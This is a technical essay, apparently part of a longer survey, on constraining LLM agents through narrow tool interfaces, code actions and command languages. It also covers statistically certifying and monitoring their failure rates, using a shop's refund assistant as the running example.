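Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested the difference between informing a model and enforcing a condition more directly. Their agents had to count the records in a catalogue that matched several conditions, but the catalogue sometimes misapplied a condition and returned a plausible wrong number. The program around the model could detect this with extra queries, because the counts have to add up:

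N(kettle and cracked) + N(kettle and not cracked) = N(kettle)

If there are 120 kettles and the catalogue ignores the condition about cracks, it returns 120 for both counts on the left, and their sum is 240.

The next table shows what seven open models did with faulty counts, averaged over the models.

| What the program did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Warned the model that the count had failed the check | 70.1% |
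| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count and accepted only checked ones | 1.7% |

The warning alone did little because the models usually reported the bad number anyway. Allowing them to give no answer helped a lot on average, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the program withheld the number, no model answered wrongly more than 4% of the time. For three versions of GPT-5.6, the rate of wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

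These faults were in data that a tool returned, whereas most of the call-site study concerns what a model writes. The method also avoids wrong answers mainly by not answering. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of the tasks had faults, the protected agents would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% for unprotected agents. In the shop, the unanswered cases would go to staff.

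## What flexibility does a narrow interface give up?

Output formats can lower accuracy, and security designs can reduce the number of tasks completed. A narrow interface also reduces coverage, the share of real requests that it can represent in full. Coverage measures breadth, one of the three tests of a useful precondition.

### One message, several requests

In the strictest version of the refund tool, the model picks one of the customer's refundable orders or "none of these", then one of four reasons, and code looks up the price. Suppose a customer writes:

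*The lid of my kettle arrived cracked. I'll keep the kettle if you refund $10 and send a new lid. I'd also like an apology, because this is the second time.*

A clerk could settle this in a minute, but the tool has no place for most of it.

| What the customer wants | Nearest thing the tool can express | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 back | A full refund of $34 | The amount |
| A new lid | Nothing | The whole request |
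| An apology | Nothing, though the reply can say sorry | The record of a repeated fault |
| To keep the kettle if the shop does both | Nothing | The link between the requests |

If the model makes a refund call anyway, it has to choose the nearest valid one, a full refund for a damaged kettle. That call passes every check, but the customer gets $24 more than they asked for and still has a cracked lid. If the model picks "none of these", the customer gets nothing until somebody reads the message.

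Doubts disappear in the same way. Another customer might write, "It may have cracked when I dropped the box, I'm not sure." The closest available reason is "damaged", so the resulting call looks the same as the call for a customer who opened the box and found broken pieces.

The shop can't measure coverage from its stored calls, because a forced choice looks like any other valid call. Someone has to compare a sample of the original messages with the calls the model made.

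### What the remedies cost

The easiest fix is to add an "other" value with a text box. As with the "details" box on the refund form, the shop must then either pay staff to read the text or let a model act on free text again.

A clarifying question takes the customer's time, and some customers will give up before answering. It also works only when one of the possible answers fits. "Do you want a refund for the kettle or the toaster?" settles an ambiguity, but a customer who wants $10 and a lid has no right answer to "Do you want a refund or not?"

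A shop can hand messages that don't fit the interface to a person, who can deal with nearly anything. If one message in ten doesn't fit and each of those takes five minutes, 1,000 messages need more than eight hours of staff time.

More fields would let the program handle the request itself. Suppose the designer adds these:

- a refund of nothing, the full price, or a whole number of dollars from 1 to 33 (35 options)
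- a replacement of nothing, a part or the whole item (3 options)
- an apology, yes or no (2 options)

That makes 35 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, or 209 without the empty one. With two orders and four reasons, the number of possible calls rises from 9 to

2 × 4 × 209 + 1 = 1,673

A designer doesn't have to test every dollar amount, but still has to decide which combinations make sense. One of the new calls refunds $34 and sends a new $34 kettle, so the most a single call can cost the shop doubles unless code forbids the combination. The form still can't record that the customer will keep the kettle only if the shop does both things.

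### Commands from a small language

Chatbots designed before large language models have to sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as "replace card" or "block card". Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, point out that "I lost my wallet" could mean either, and that the sorting often discards useful information. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes agents of this kind, built on fixed dialogue flows, as tightly controlled but rigid and laborious to update.

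Bocklisch and colleagues at the chatbot company Rasa replace the list of intents with a small command language. A language model reads the whole conversation and writes usually one to three commands. The seven available commands start a process, cancel a process, fill in a value, prompt the user to choose between processes, answer from a knowledge base, make small talk, or hand over to a person. Ordinary code validates the commands and runs the process, which a developer has written as a list of steps, so the model never determines the next step.

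A command language holds more than a single label because the model can combine commands. If a user corrects an amount to $45 and asks for their balance in the same message, the model writes one command for each. In the shop, the message about the lid might become:

```
StartFlow(refund)
SetSlot(order, 58213)
SetSlot(amount, 10)
StartFlow(replace_part)
```

The interface keeps both practical requests if a developer has written a process for replacing parts. At best, it treats the apology as small talk, and it still loses the link between the requests.

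Later systems recover some coverage by letting a model make some of the decisions that this design leaves to code. *CoDial* (2025) has a model turn a diagram of a conversation into a program. When no rule in the program matches what the user wrote, another model can produce the reply, using the actions in the diagram and some fallback actions. *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for comparing dialogue systems, includes one version in which code runs the modules in a fixed order and another in which a model picks the next module.

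### Agents that write code

An agent with typed tools, the second design, chooses its own steps but makes each call through a schema. In the third design, the model writes a program that calls the tools. For a customer who says that everything arrived broken, it might write:

```
for order in my_orders():
    if courier_report(order).condition == "broken":
        refund(order, "damaged")
```

With typed calls, the model would usually have to request the reports, read them, and then request each refund. The program does all of this in one step and keeps the reports out of the model's context.

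The refund function can still check ownership and price when the model writes code, but the designer can no longer list what a single action might do, because the model can write any number of programs. The $34 limit applies to each refund, and the loop can make several. The shop also has to run the program in a sandbox, since generated code opens more routes for an attacker. A shell or a browser allows even more. An agent that clicks through the shop's admin pages can do whatever those pages let staff do, with no schema to restrict it.

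### How much do code actions gain?

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared the two styles on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools for billing, support and similar work. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. The agents were three open models:

| Model | Success, typed calls | Success, code | Tokens per task, typed calls | Tokens per task, code |
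|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Typed calls use more tokens than code because the program sends every tool's schema to the model on every turn and copies every result back through it. In a small test with 2,000 tools, the schemas no longer fit in Qwen's context, so it failed every task with typed calls but solved nine out of ten with code. Gemma's small gain in success could be due to chance.

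These gains depended on notes that Rai had added to each tool, describing the fields and types it returns. Without the notes, success with code fell to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below their scores with typed calls. A program has to use a result before the model has seen it, so a wrong guess about the result's fields can break everything that follows. Rai wrote the notes by hand and refined them on similar tasks, so the gains might be smaller with a real catalogue of tools.

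A strong current model also did better with code. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through the same set of movements, either as tool calls or as functions in a program. Success over 700 tasks rose from 63.1% with tool calls to 71.7% with code. On tasks that both versions solved, the cost fell from $1.63 to $0.74. Both versions had the same limit on model calls, which favours code because one program can carry out many movements.

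In one of these tasks, the robot had to put a coffee pot on a stove, and both versions dropped it. None of the robot's tools could calculate the angle of the lid, so the version that wrote code wrote its own calculation. It then used the angle to turn the pot upright and set it over the burner.

Results across a wider range of models are less one-sided. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Code matched or beat typed calls for 11 of them, but the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with typed calls (78.6%). Three OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters "\n" where the program needed a line break. Without those three, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for typed calls. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's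 generation. This is only partly convincing, since GPT-5.4 mini made the mistake and the earlier GPT-5 nano didn't. The tools returned only their own arguments, so the test measured whether models wrote the right calls, not whether they could finish a job.

Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 typed calls in a single step without error, but failed completely at 100. With code, it made all 100 correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with either typed calls or code.

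Restricting a coding agent's tools mostly affects cost. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, left Claude Code and Codex with only one tool, which runs code. Pass rates changed by less than three percentage points. Compared with the cheapest alternative, Claude Code's cost fell by 24.6% on computing tasks, and Codex's fell by 19.9% on repairs to existing software. Claude Code's cost rose by 14.4% on the same repairs, although that could be chance. It produced 40% more output on those repairs, partly because it had to write a script for every edit.

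More structure can also save money, and a tool that fits the job seems able to compete with a general one. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave coding agents structured actions for working with code, and repair costs fell by 17% to 33% for three models while success rates rose.

### Which way have products moved?

Cloudflare and Anthropic both let models call tools through code, mainly to keep tool descriptions and intermediate data out of the context. Patel and colleagues still describe typed calls as the dominant interface in deployed systems, though they cite only one memory system as evidence.

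Salesforce has moved Agentforce, its platform for customer-service agents, towards fixed paths. In the earlier design, the model made every decision, from interpreting the request to choosing an action. Salesforce now argues that a loan approval or an inventory transfer can't depend on an agent that may reason differently each time. In the 2025 interview *Agentforce’s Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent helping someone fill in a form. When the user asks about the weather in Austin, the agent loses track of the form. The new design keeps the user's place in a graph of steps, and code controls the moves between them.

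Mui doesn't want to return to plain decision trees, which need rewriting whenever a business adds a product line. Kharrat, a product director at the company, lists six levels of control. At the lowest, the model chooses actions without instructions, and at the highest, the actions are scripted. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the interview gives no figures for the better results reported at Salesforce's help site.

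The two trends have different causes. Writing code helps most when nobody knows in advance which steps a task will need. A company that processes refunds or loans already knows the steps and wants the agent to follow them every time.

### Do better models still need narrow interfaces?

Critics of narrow interfaces argue that a form can accept only the requests its designer foresaw. As models improve, they make fewer of the mistakes that the form prevents, but the form still excludes just as many requests. Patel and colleagues describe typed calls as a design choice, not a necessity, for models that can write code.

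The opposing argument is that people give more capable agents more access, so each remaining mistake can do more damage. Success rates don't capture this, because they count a wrong payment and an unfinished task as one failure each. Even a high success rate may be too low for regulated work. An executive quoted by Salesforce Ben, a trade news site, said 90% consistency is not acceptable in financial services or healthcare. Sharma and Mehta, who favour small models behind strict schemas, also want a second check or a person's approval before payments.

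A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let u be the share of requests that the narrow assistant hands to staff and h the cost of each. Let e be the free agent's error rate and L the average loss from an error. Ignoring the narrow assistant's own mistakes, the free agent is cheaper when

e × L < u × h

If the narrow assistant hands over 10% of requests at $4 each, and an error costs $34, the free agent is cheaper when it errs on fewer than about 1.2% of requests. If the free agent can also issue vouchers and change accounts, so that an average error costs $340, it is cheaper only when it errs on fewer than 0.12%. Giving it more access therefore strengthens the case for it only if its error rate falls faster than the cost of an average error rises. An attacker can also push the error rate far above what ordinary customers produce.

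Some restrictions also block fewer good requests as models improve. If the model rarely writes an invalid payment call, a check on the payment function blocks few good calls. But if a form has no field for a new lid, customers who need one can't request it, however good the model is. This is a reason to loosen the limits on what customers can ask for and how the model finds information before loosening the checks on what it can pay.

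The best design also depends on the structure of the task. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that code used fewer tokens than typed calls and usually did about as well. But on some three-server tasks, the program left out a branch, which an agent working step by step could have noticed and corrected. They tested only older GPT models, but the reason for the mistake applies more widely, because an agent has to write a program's conditions before running it.

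| Kind of task | Design it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Many lookups, long chains of calls, large tables | Code | Intermediate data stays out of the model's context |
| A problem that no existing tool handles | Code | The model can write the missing calculation |
| Search or summary in which each result changes the next step | Typed calls, one at a time | The model can change course after each result |
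| Payments, approvals and other known processes | Commands, with fixed code for the steps | The steps are the same every time, and staff can audit them |

A single assistant can use more than one of these. The shop's model could write code to search old orders and courier reports, with read-only access. It could then issue a command that starts the refund process, in which code checks the order and the amount. The request for $10, a new lid and an apology would go to staff, until so many customers ask for the same thing that a new process is justified.

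## What can a designer claim about a narrowed system, and how is the claim tested?

Before letting the assistant pay refunds, the shop's managers will want to know how often it will get one wrong. A designer can answer with four kinds of claim, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Example from the shop | Evidence | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of every output by construction | No call refunds more than the order's price | A proof, or a careful reading of the code that sets the amount | A bug in that code |
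| True of every listed input | Every prompt from the refund form leads to the right decision | A run of every prompt, with staff checking the results | A change to the model or its settings |
| True with a stated probability | The assistant mishandles at most 0.1% of messages like last month's | A random sample of those messages | A change to the model or to the mix of messages |
| Observed on a benchmark | The model made no errors on 26 test tasks | The test results | Any difference between the tasks and the shop's work |

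The first claim holds for every model and every message, including hostile ones, but it covers only what ordinary code controls. The last claim is weak even if the system makes no errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 tasks when they tested reworded customer requests. A system that completed 26 tasks without an error could still have a true error rate of nearly 11%, and even that figure assumes the tasks were drawn at random from the shop's own messages.

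### Running every prompt

The refund form without a free-text box can produce only 720 prompts. If the shop pins the model and its settings and serves it deterministically, one run of each prompt shows what the model will do every time. The only remaining uncertainty is whether staff judged the results correctly.

If the model gets 11 of the 720 wrong, the shop can send those 11 to staff and keep the other 709 as its precondition. A random test of free text doesn't allow this repair, because it finds only some of the failing messages.

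If serving isn't deterministic, each prompt has a probability of failure instead of a fixed result. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Under the one-sided form of the standard formula they start from, showing with 95% confidence that one prompt fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure. Showing this for all 720 prompts at once takes 953 failure-free runs of each, or 686,160 in total, because more prompts mean more chances that one that fails too often will pass by luck. A shop that can't control its provider's servers would probably do better to claim a failure rate averaged over all the prompts.

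Sampling is also a poor way to prove that a rare failure exists. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the researchers' test prompts never produced a harmful reply, so the lower bound on its failure rate stayed at zero. Their method steers the search towards harmful replies, then adds up the model's probabilities for the ones it finds. If a harmful reply consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the model writes it 1% of the time, so the failure rate is at least 1%. This lower bound is certain, but it can't show that a prompt is safe, and the search needs access to the model's internal states.

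### What 3,000 clean cases show

With a free-text box, the shop has to sample. It draws n past messages at random, runs the assistant on each and has staff grade the calls. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 clean cases, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method from 1934 that also handles tests with failures. One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16%.

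A small test without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports no failures in 41 cases, which puts an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a failure, and staff would need 2,500 hours to grade them at 30 seconds each.

The bound is also too low if the shop used the same test to pick its template. If it tries 20 templates on the same 3,000 messages and keeps one that made no mistakes, that template may just have been lucky. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this, in prompts that tell a model to screen out attacks, by dividing the allowed chance of error among all the candidates. With 20 templates, 0.05 becomes 0.0025 and the bound doubles to 0.2%. The shop can avoid this increase by choosing the template on one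 set of messages and testing it on another. Likewise, a team that fixes a failure needs new messages before it can quote the bound again.

Graders can miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of wrong calls, 3,000 apparently clean cases give an upper bound on the error rate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Language models could miss more errors than staff do, since the panel of models in Gurram's study missed most of the errors that the altered tool calls had caused.

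### Different customers and opponents

The bound applies only to messages from the distribution the shop sampled. Suppose the assistant handles every ordinary message correctly but fails on 10% of messages with a condition, such as "unless the replacement ships today". If one message in 1,000 contains a condition, the failure rate is 0.01%, and a test of 3,000 messages has a 74% chance of finding no failure. If the shop then starts offering replacements and one message in ten contains a condition, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the bound, although the assistant hasn't changed.

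*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of such a shift. Small models answered only when their stated confidence passed a threshold chosen on ARC science questions to meet a 20% error limit. With the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded that limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

An attacker is harder to guard against than a shift in the inputs, because he can send the same failing message every time. Researchers can certify some systems against chosen changes to a prompt, but this takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a million samples per prompt to certify that a defence still detects a harmful prompt after limited edits or an added ending. Testing 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate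 applies to a single prompt, so the method can't cover every message an attacker might write to the shop.

### Certifying a model over a distribution of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts and testing a model on it. The programmer builds a graph whose nodes hold facts or questions. The program then draws random parts of the graph and puts them into sentence templates. In a conversation test, for example, each node is a question, edges join questions with related meanings, and a random path becomes a conversation of several turns. The draws are independent, as the Clopper–Pearson method requires.

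The main results show failures. With 95% confidence, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts from an adversarial set. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave safe responses at most 10% of the time in driving scenes with right turns in the rain. Chaudhary and colleagues also cite earlier projects that certified fairness, reading comprehension, safety over several turns and an agent's choice of tools. Showing that a model often fails takes far fewer samples than showing that it fails less than once in 1,000.

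For the refund assistant, the graph could hold items, faults, conditions and styles of writing. The graph would then show exactly which messages the figure covers. But the designer would be guessing the mix, so the bound wouldn't apply to real customers. Last month's messages have a realistic mix, but a sample of 3,000 might include only three with a condition. The shop should use both and report the two figures separately.

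### Contracts that hold with a probability

A probabilistic contract adds a number to the usual pair of assumption A and guarantee G. The component must meet the contract with probability at least p over a stated distribution of runs. Researchers differ on how to count runs in which the assumption fails. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, count them as successes:

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A and not G)

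The alternative is to leave them out:

P(G | A) = P(A and G) / P(A)

Suppose an assistant assumes that each message concerns a single order, and it mishandles 5% of the messages that do. Its accuracy on those messages is 95%. If 60% of all messages meet the assumption, then 97% of all messages either break it or are handled correctly. If only 10% meet it, that share rises to 99.5%, although the assistant is no better. A shop that quotes this share should therefore also report how often the assumption holds.

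### Five stages at 99%

Suppose each refund passes through five stages, which rewrite the message, find the order, apply the policy, make the payment and write the reply. Each stage works 99% of the time.

If the failures are independent: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%
However the failures are related: at least 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 95%

The second line is the same worst-case bound used for the groups of checks in a tool contract. It is barely lower than the first, so assuming independence makes little difference when failures are rare. A single weak stage matters more, because if the assistant finds the right order only 90% of the time, no improvement elsewhere can raise the total above 90%.

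When the 99% figures come from tests, their confidence levels combine as well. If five independent tests each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all five bounds are right may be only 77% (0.95⁵). Reaching 95% overall requires 99% confidence in each test, which takes 459 clean cases per stage, or 2,295 in total. Testing the whole assistant from message to reply would take only 59 clean cases to show the same 95% success rate. Dividing a system into stages helps to locate faults, but it is a poor way to reduce testing unless the designer can prove some of the stages correct.

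Each stage's figure also has to hold for the inputs that the previous stage actually produces. The chain rule of probability makes this explicit:

P(all succeed) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ and G₂) × …

Suppose staff tested the policy stage on requests they had written themselves, each about one item, and it got 99% right. In use, the rewriting stage produces accurate requests, but a fifth of them list two items, and the policy stage gets only 60% of those right. Its actual success rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%, and the lower bound on the success rate of all five stages together falls from 95% to 87.2%. To avoid this overestimate, the shop should run real messages through the earlier stages and test each later stage on their output.

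### An argument for three layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's request and the rules. The second checks whether the robot may act in the current situation, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's speed and force as it moves. Each later layer uses information that the previous one didn't have, and assumes what the previous one guarantees.

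In a worked example, the three layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, so the whole system succeeds at least 77% of the time. If the second and third layers succeed 94% and 96% of the time on plans that have passed the earlier checks, the chain rule gives 85.7% for the whole system. These numbers are illustrative, and they can't all describe one system, because another exact formula in the same example gives 82.6%.

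The argument fits a robot better than a shop's refund assistant. A robot can do irreversible harm as soon as it starts to move, so its plan needs a check before it can observe everything else. The refund assistant does nothing irreversible until the payment, so a single check just before the payment can use the message, the records and the proposed call together.

Bensalem and colleagues are more persuasive about why the bounds are hard to measure. The steps in an agent's run depend on one another, so they aren't independent samples, and layers that use the same model may fail together. Bensalem and colleagues present their bounds as a certification target that nobody can fully meet yet. A shop can avoid part of the problem by counting each conversation as one case, rather than each step.

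### Proving one part and testing the rest

Vin and colleagues show how proving some cases leaves more testing time for the rest. In their main example, a car that brakes automatically measures the distance ahead by radar, laser and camera, and uses the median of the three. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera is wrong. Proofs like this one covered 35% of the simulated situations, and the tool, ScenicProver, used all its testing time on the other 65%.

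After eight hours, the tool could guarantee, with 99.8% confidence, a 94.59% probability that the car kept a safe distance. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55% at the same confidence, a figure the tool's mixed method had exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second example, with a drone, the mixed method gave 99.81% and whole-system testing gave 99.61%. Both examples are simplified simulations without a language model, and the researchers assumed that the manufacturers' guarantees were true.

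The shop could divide its refunds similarly. Suppose 60% come through the form, for which staff have checked every prompt, and 40% come through free text, with a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.4 × 0.1% = 0.04%, as long as the share of free text doesn't grow.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules concern a whole conversation, such as "no refund before a policy check". Each call in a conversation can be valid by itself even if the calls come in the wrong order, so a schema can't enforce this rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. In this notation, the rule is

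(¬refund until check) or (always ¬refund)

Their program, ContrAgent, updates its record of each rule after every tool call and blocks any call that would break a rule permanently. A rule such as "send a confirmation after each refund" can't fail until the conversation ends, so the program keeps it pending and reminds the agent.

The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company's written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

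| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker Gemini model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks (68% with ContrAgent).

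For a rule that ContrAgent can express, the shop can claim that every conversation obeys it by construction, provided that every tool call passes through the program. But many failures fall outside ContrAgent's rules. In recorded conversations from 23 models, the rules caught between 55% and 100% of unsafe conversations, depending on the model. The program checks tool calls, so it can't determine which order a customer meant. Language models helped write the rules, and people had to review them. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

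Xiao and colleagues also used the rules to score finished conversations from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking a rule at least once. The main cause was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model completed 19% to 59% of tasks with no violations. Checking only the final result would miss these violations.

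### Monitoring the assumptions

ContrAgent reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. If the service that authorizes refunds sends invalid data, for example, the shop can see that the agent isn't at fault. The shop should also monitor the assumption behind its 0.1% bound, that messages still resemble last month's. A program can track the length of messages, how many contain "unless" and how often the model picks "none of these". If the share of messages with conditions rose from 0.1% to 10%, a few hundred messages would be enough to detect the change. The change would show that the old bound might no longer apply, but not that the assistant was failing more often.

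To measure the failure rate itself, staff have to grade a new random sample. If the rate rises to 1%, a weekly sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it rises only to 0.3%, the chance is 59%. Complaints will reveal some mistakes sooner, but few customers will report a refund they weren't owed.

### Testing again after a model update

A model update voids a statistical claim but not a claim by construction, which doesn't depend on the model. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), a certificate holds only if the model's weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same between testing and use. Bensalem and colleagues note that a designer can keep the contracts after an update but has to estimate their probabilities again.

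In contract theory, a new component can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, a relation called refinement. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, automate calculations with temporal contracts of this kind, though without probabilities. When the component is a language model, the shop has to test whether the new version still guarantees as much.

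The second test can take much less work than the first. A program can rerun the form's 720 prompts and show staff only the changed decisions, though they also need to read any reworded replies. For free text, the shop already has 3,000 graded calls, so if the new model produces a different call for 60 of those messages, staff need to grade only those 60 calls. The result is a fair test of the new model if nobody used the 3,000 messages to train it or adjust its prompt.

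Vin and colleagues point out that when a system is divided into components, only the changed ones need new tests. This works if the guarantees for the other components cover every input that meets their assumptions, as a proof does. A tested success rate, however, depends on the inputs in the test. If the shop replaces the model that rewrites messages, it should therefore also retest the policy stage, which reads the rewritten messages.

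A provider may also change a hosted model without notice. The shop can check for this by rerunning the 720 prompts every night. If any decision has changed, the program can send all refunds to staff until someone repeats the tests.
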